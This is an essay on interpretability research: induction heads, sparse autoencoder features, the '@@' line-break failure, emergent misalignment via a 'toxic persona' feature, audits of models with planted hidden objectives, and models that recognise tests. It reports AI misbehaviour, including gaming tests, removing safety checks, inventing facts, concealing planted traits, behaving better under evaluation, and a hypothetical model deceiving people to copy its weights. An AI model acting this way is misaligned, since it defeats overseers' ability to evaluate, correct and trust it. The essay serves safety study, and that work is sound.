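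*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) divides Boyd's account of property clusters into three parts, each of which can be applied to induction heads. The first is that the properties tend to occur together. Trott, citing earlier research, reports that induction heads appear in models of many sizes, develop in similar ways during training and tend to lie at similar relative depths. They also depend on a previous-token head, which the attention test does not check for.

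We can work out part of this dependence without examining any model. A head in the first layer can compare only the tokens themselves and their positions, so it has no information about what came before another token. An ordinary transformer, including one that nobody has trained yet, therefore cannot have an induction head in its first layer.

Reynolds's next requirement is a causal mechanism that keeps the properties together. Training is the obvious candidate. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a head that continues them reduces the model's errors, and the transformer's design limits how a head can do this. Wang and Murfet's experiment supports this explanation, since ignoring the most relevant training words almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Induction heads may resemble one another because of how each model is trained, much as mallards do because of how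 each generation arises. A model that formed the same heads from text without any repetition would count against this explanation.

Property clusters can also have vague boundaries and take more than one form. Some induction heads respond to looser matches as well as exact repetitions. The attention score is continuous, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a head as an induction head.

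The main evidence against treating induction heads as a single kind concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for much of this ability. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported that in-context learning depends mainly on a different type of head, especially in larger models, and that many of these heads started as induction heads earlier in training. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words, and found that the two kinds matter for different tasks.

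The name "induction head" supports some predictions better than others. Someone who finds an induction head in a new model can reasonably expect a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but has much less reason to expect that ablating the induction head will stop the model learning from examples. Similarly, carvers could rely on any piece called "jade" to be tough, but could not infer its density from the name.

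The evidence that named features are real kinds is weaker, since even features in random networks can be given plausible names. A match in direction is more informative than a name. When Lim and colleagues paired features from different autoencoders by direction, the partners tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with no more than 0.03 for a feature's second-best match. But each pair of autoencoders described the same language model, so this result is not evidence that features with the same name behave alike in different models.

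The refusal direction is a better candidate. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 chat models, and changing it altered how often the model refused, but they had to locate it separately each time. It would be a more useful kind if researchers could use its behavior in some models to predict something else about a new one, such as which jailbreaks would work on it.

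## Predicting unseen failures and hidden traits in large language models

Developers cannot try every jailbreak on a language model before they release it, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still misbehave in use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use.

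They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the activations of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Two observations encouraged them. Although the autoencoders were trained only on text, a feature that responded to written mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it. Another feature responded both to security flaws in computer code and to general discussion of such flaws. An autoencoder trained on enough writing about a danger might therefore have a feature that responds to a real instance of it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a similar "eye" feature that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to lines of code that draw eyes.

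The pictures were new to the autoencoders but not to Claude, which Anthropic had trained on images as well as text. That training favored processing a photograph of the bridge and the bridge's name in similar ways. The result is good evidence that a feature can apply beyond the autoencoder's training data, but weaker evidence that it can apply to inputs unlike anything in Claude's own training. Even success beyond the autoencoder's data is not guaranteed, since an autoencoder trained on web text had no good feature for refusal. Templeton and colleagues call their observations very preliminary.

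### An input that misleads a character count

A stricter test is to predict a particular failure from a model's internals and then see whether it happens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for a harmless ability, breaking lines of text at the right place. Suppose a document has a limit of 50 characters per line, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The line has 42 characters, and adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the next word has to go on a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit. Line breaking is hard for a language model because its tokens don't indicate how many characters they contain.

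Gurnee and colleagues worked out the main steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, does this.

1. **Several attention heads in the first two layers jointly estimate the number of characters since the last line break.** Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens.
2. **Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines.** The result is an estimate of how many characters remain.
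3. **Later layers combine that estimate with the length of the likely next word.** If the word is too long, the model predicts a line break.

To test this account, researchers replaced the activations that held the count with the average activations for a different count. The model then changed where it broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined the counting heads on a wider range of text. In records of changes to computer code, some heads that usually attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@", a marker that programmers' tools insert and after which it can make sense to restart the count. They predicted that "@@" would also divert these heads in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. To test this, they inserted it in the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to the marker, and this disrupted the model's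 prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the change.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs at the same positions. With most pairs, a line break usually remained the model's most likely prediction. A few disrupted this prediction badly, and most of these also looked like pieces of code. Pairs that diverted the counting heads' attention more tended to have larger effects. The marker also caused errors when the model had to identify the shorter of two lines, apparently because the model measured only the text after the marker.

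The prediction came before the test and followed from an account of what the heads do. However, it was only that the count would go wrong, with no estimate of how far the probability would fall. It also depended on observing the heads with "@@" in code, so only the step to ordinary prose was new. Someone who had never looked inside the model could have found similar failures by trying the 180 pairs, but would have needed a reason to insert pairs of characters.

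### A warning sign in mixed training data

Templeton and colleagues had asked whether features could reveal that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) had made a model more likely to misbehave. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

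Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. To find the cause, they used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on 44 test prompts and steered the model with each by adding the feature's direction to the activations. Ten had especially strong effects on misaligned answers.

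The strongest feature activated mainly on the speech of morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Among the models they compared, the rise in this feature's activation was enough by itself to distinguish every misaligned model from every aligned one.

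They suggest that a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many sorts of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including a malicious character, which also does other bad things. If this is right, bad car advice and bank robbery go together because they have a common cause inside the model.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the feature could give an early warning of misalignment. They fine-tuned separate models on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. When 5 per cent of the examples, or 300, were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

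"Early" here means at a smaller share of bad data, not at an earlier time. Nobody watched a model with 5 per cent bad data and saw it misbehave later. The feature indicated what would happen if a developer used more data of the same kind, which would help someone check a training set. It does not establish that the 5 per cent model had a hidden trait. That model may have scored zero because it misbehaved too rarely for 44 prompts to reveal it, which is the problem that methods for estimating rare outputs address. Alternatively, the feature may not affect answers until it reaches a certain strength.

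A second experiment comes closer to revealing a hidden trait. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as altering the tests meant to check the code. This model also scored zero for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. On other tests, the cheating model was more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it did not have, remove safety checks and invent facts about recent events.

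The feature was more active in a model whose faults the main test had missed. But Wang and colleagues chose the other tests because they already suspected subtler misbehaviour, not because of the feature's activity. And steering with the feature increased only two of the three faults. It did not increase confident answers that required tools the model lacked. A different feature, connected with lying, had a strong effect on those.

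The method also used 44 prompts already known to produce misaligned answers, which a developer facing an unknown fault would lack. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had increased most, along with three features for sarcasm. Someone who did not know what to look for would have had to recognise from that list that these features were important.

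The account seems to apply to models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data again strengthened features connected with deception, sarcasm and the characters people use in jailbreaks. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

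### Auditing models with planted traits

Auditors of a new model usually do not know what fault they are looking for, or whether there is one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic staged such an audit. They trained a model on invented reports that reward models, which are programs that score answers during training, have certain flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to give whatever answers it predicted a reward model would score highly. The model then put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong.

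The model also exploited reported flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. An auditor who knew the model's objective and what it had read about reward models could have predicted new odd habits, but would have had little basis for doing so from a list of its existing ones alone.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. Wang and colleagues note that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

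This comparison can't separate the value of the model's internals from the value of its training data, since the fourth team had neither. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

Later experiments used AI agents as auditors, which allowed many more comparisons. In *AuditBench* (2026), agents looked for planted behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, in models that had also been trained not to confess them. Every agent could chat with the model, and some had an extra tool. Tools that organised the questioning and needed no access to the model's internals worked best. Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for one group of models, which had learned the behaviour from invented documents,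 but made little difference for models that had learned it from sample conversations.

Even when a method that uses a model's internals really improves an audit, the internals may have little to do with the improvement. For example, a description of a feature may lead an auditor to ask a better question that somebody could have asked without it. *Pando* (2026) addresses this by giving each method the same record of questions and answers, and by using models that explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any method that used its internals. Internals helped only when a method isolated the features the decision depended on.

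The benefit also varies with the trait. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), agents looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for a clinical setting. All three tools that used the models' internals helped the agents find biases about race, but steering lowered their success by 0.21 for biases about age. Models that stated their bias more often were easier to audit by questioning alone (correlation 0.79).

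These results are less discouraging for interpretability than they may appear, because examining a model's internals can add little when the model readily reveals a planted trait in conversation. But they are not evidence that examining internals would do better on traits that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

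### Whether a model recognises a test

Whoever plants a trait in a model knows the right answer, but there is no known answer to check against for how a model behaves when it takes a situation to be real. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its scores will be too favourable. Reading "this is a test" from its activations with a probe does not establish that its scores are inflated, because the model might recognise a test and behave no differently.

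In 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. During tests, the model had sometimes written that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed directions in its activations connected with this suspicion and ran tests again, some misbehaviour became more common. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cited this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

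The experiment supports a prediction that the model would misbehave more often in real use than in ordinary tests. For example, suppose a model deceives a user in none of 200 tests, but in 10 of 200 when researchers suppress the direction. It may have behaved well before because it recognised the tests, or suppressing the direction may have disrupted something else, such as its general caution. Researchers can check for general disruption by suppressing random directions by the same amount. If that leads to only one deception in 200 tests, general disruption is an unlikely explanation, but the chosen direction might still represent caution as well as suspicion of being tested.

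In the 2025 essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda suggests editing the reasoning that many models write before they answer, so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not in a test. If this had the same effect as intervening on the model's internals, the two results together would be better evidence than either alone, because the two methods are unlikely to disrupt the model in the same way. Neither method directly checks real use, where developers would have to notice the misbehaviour themselves.

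### Why finding nothing proves less

Each finding so far is of something present in a model: a head that "@@" distracts, a feature that fine-tuning strengthens, a planted objective. A "test set for safety" would also have to support the conclusion that a model is safe because researchers searched it and found nothing bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden tendency to deceive, and a search of the models' internals detects it in 50 of them but also wrongly flags 9 of the other 900.

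| | Search finds a sign | Search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with the tendency | 50 | 50 |
| 900 models without it | 9 | 891 |

Before the search, the chance that a given model has the tendency is 10 per cent. If the search finds a sign, the chance rises to 50/59, or about 85 per cent. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 50/941, or about 5 per cent. For that chance to fall to 0.1 per cent, the search would have to detect the tendency in more than 99 of the 100 models that have it.

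The asymmetry depends on how often the search misses something. If a search missed almost nothing, a negative result would be very strong evidence, as when a proof covers every possible input. But researchers have several reasons to expect a search of a large language model to miss things.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to have a feature for what researchers are looking for. About 65 per cent of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. The team thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them all by their method would take much more computing than training Claude had. Features also vary between autoencoders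 trained on the same model, so one autoencoder may lack a feature that another has.

Researchers may also look for the wrong thing. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They later realised they had been training probes to read quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They kept looking because they knew the model could break lines, but an auditor who failed to find a hidden objective would not have that reason to continue, since they would not know whether the model had one.

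Or the relevant feature may be inactive on every input the auditors try. A model that deceives people only when it has a chance to copy its own weights might show no sign of this in a conversation about recipes.

Finding a feature is not always strong evidence either. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, but they expected these in any model trained on many stories about betrayal. They stress the difference between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. If all 1,000 models have a deception feature, finding it in a particular model leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

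A positive finding becomes stronger when it leads to further tests. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed to have done so, although it cannot delete a word from the conversation. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this reply. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it. This test might have exposed the mistake if they had misunderstood the feature. Researchers cannot run such a test when their search finds no feature to strengthen.

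### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the hopeful side of the dispute in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He observes that developers can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works, and suggests that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. A related argument is that a deceptive model could much more easily tell its developers what they want to hear than disguise its internal computations.

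Nanda once accepted this argument but rejects its conclusion in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He agrees that behaviour alone is an unreliable guide, but thinks people have not applied the same standard to interpretability. Its tools make errors, and features overlap in the activations. He also asks how researchers could prove that a model has no mechanism for deception, and whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model would be enough.

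One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. This is appealing because it would avoid the problem of proving a negative. But another commenter estimated that the best existing explanations account for no more than 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model that they try to explain. It is also unclear what a percentage of understanding measures. The model might need something in the discarded 0.1 per cent, and many parts that each make sense could still combine unexpectedly.

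Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability alongside other imperfect methods, and thinks examining a model's internals can catch some problems that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and a search of the internals misses 50 per cent. If their misses are independent, using both would miss only 10 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the same models tended to escape both methods. Nanda is uncertain about interpretability's long-term prospects, because advanced AI systems might make breakthroughs in it.

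Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has changed its work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses particular safety problems and tracks its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for the real goal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds boring but effective.

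Much of the evidence supports this approach. In *AuditBench*, organised questioning did better than reading activations. Among the networks trained on parentheses, simple attention statistics predicted the rule at least as well as the heads that researchers could interpret. But a team that trusts a probe because it detected deception in 100 known cases is again relying on a correlation, and attackers exploited the same weakness to evade monitors of harmful activations.

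A comment on Nanda's essay suggests that internals may matter more in practice than they have in audits. Companies train commercial models at length to sound friendly and helpful, whereas researchers who plant a trait usually put less effort into what the model says about itself, so what a commercial model says may reveal less about its hidden traits. This is plausible and fits the finding in *Pando* that questioning works well on models that explain themselves truthfully, but nobody has yet measured the difference on natural traits in commercial models.

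### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes that developers judge a model by how it reaches its answers as well as by the answers themselves. They could use interpretations to repair known faults, detect bad reasoning behind good answers, and predict failures before anyone sees them. To support these uses, an interpretation would have to be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong, reproducible on both new and familiar inputs, and able to make correct predictions.

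The paper illustrates the difficulty with a program that translates English into Spanish. The sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" does not give the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a masculine or feminine form, and the program uses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the program uses a masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the program is biased, or to men, in which case the neuron is no evidence of bias. Both interpretations fit every sentence like those in the training data, so researchers need sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs to decide between them.

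Even if nobody had thought of this bias, researchers might discover it by noticing that the program represents professions and genders in overlapping ways. They could then write sentences about female doctors to see whether the program makes mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues used interpretation in this way when the behaviour of the counting heads led them to insert "@@" in ordinary prose. They then checked their prediction against the model's output. Even an incomplete interpretation can be valuable for suggesting tests, because researchers don't have to treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

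The paper rates four families of methods against its three standards and finds that none meets them all. Probes meet the standard for reproducibility and may meet the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. The paper rates attention patterns as failing all three, which seems too harsh because they modestly improved predictions of which rule small networks would follow on unfamiliar strings.

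The proposal works best for failures that developers can test. Inserting "@@" in a passage or having a model translate a sentence about a female doctor takes seconds. But developers cannot test how a model behaves in a situation they are unable to reproduce, such as one with no sign of a test. They would have to rely on how well the same method had predicted behaviour elsewhere, and so far most of the evidence for that comes from planted traits, small networks and faults that researchers already knew about.
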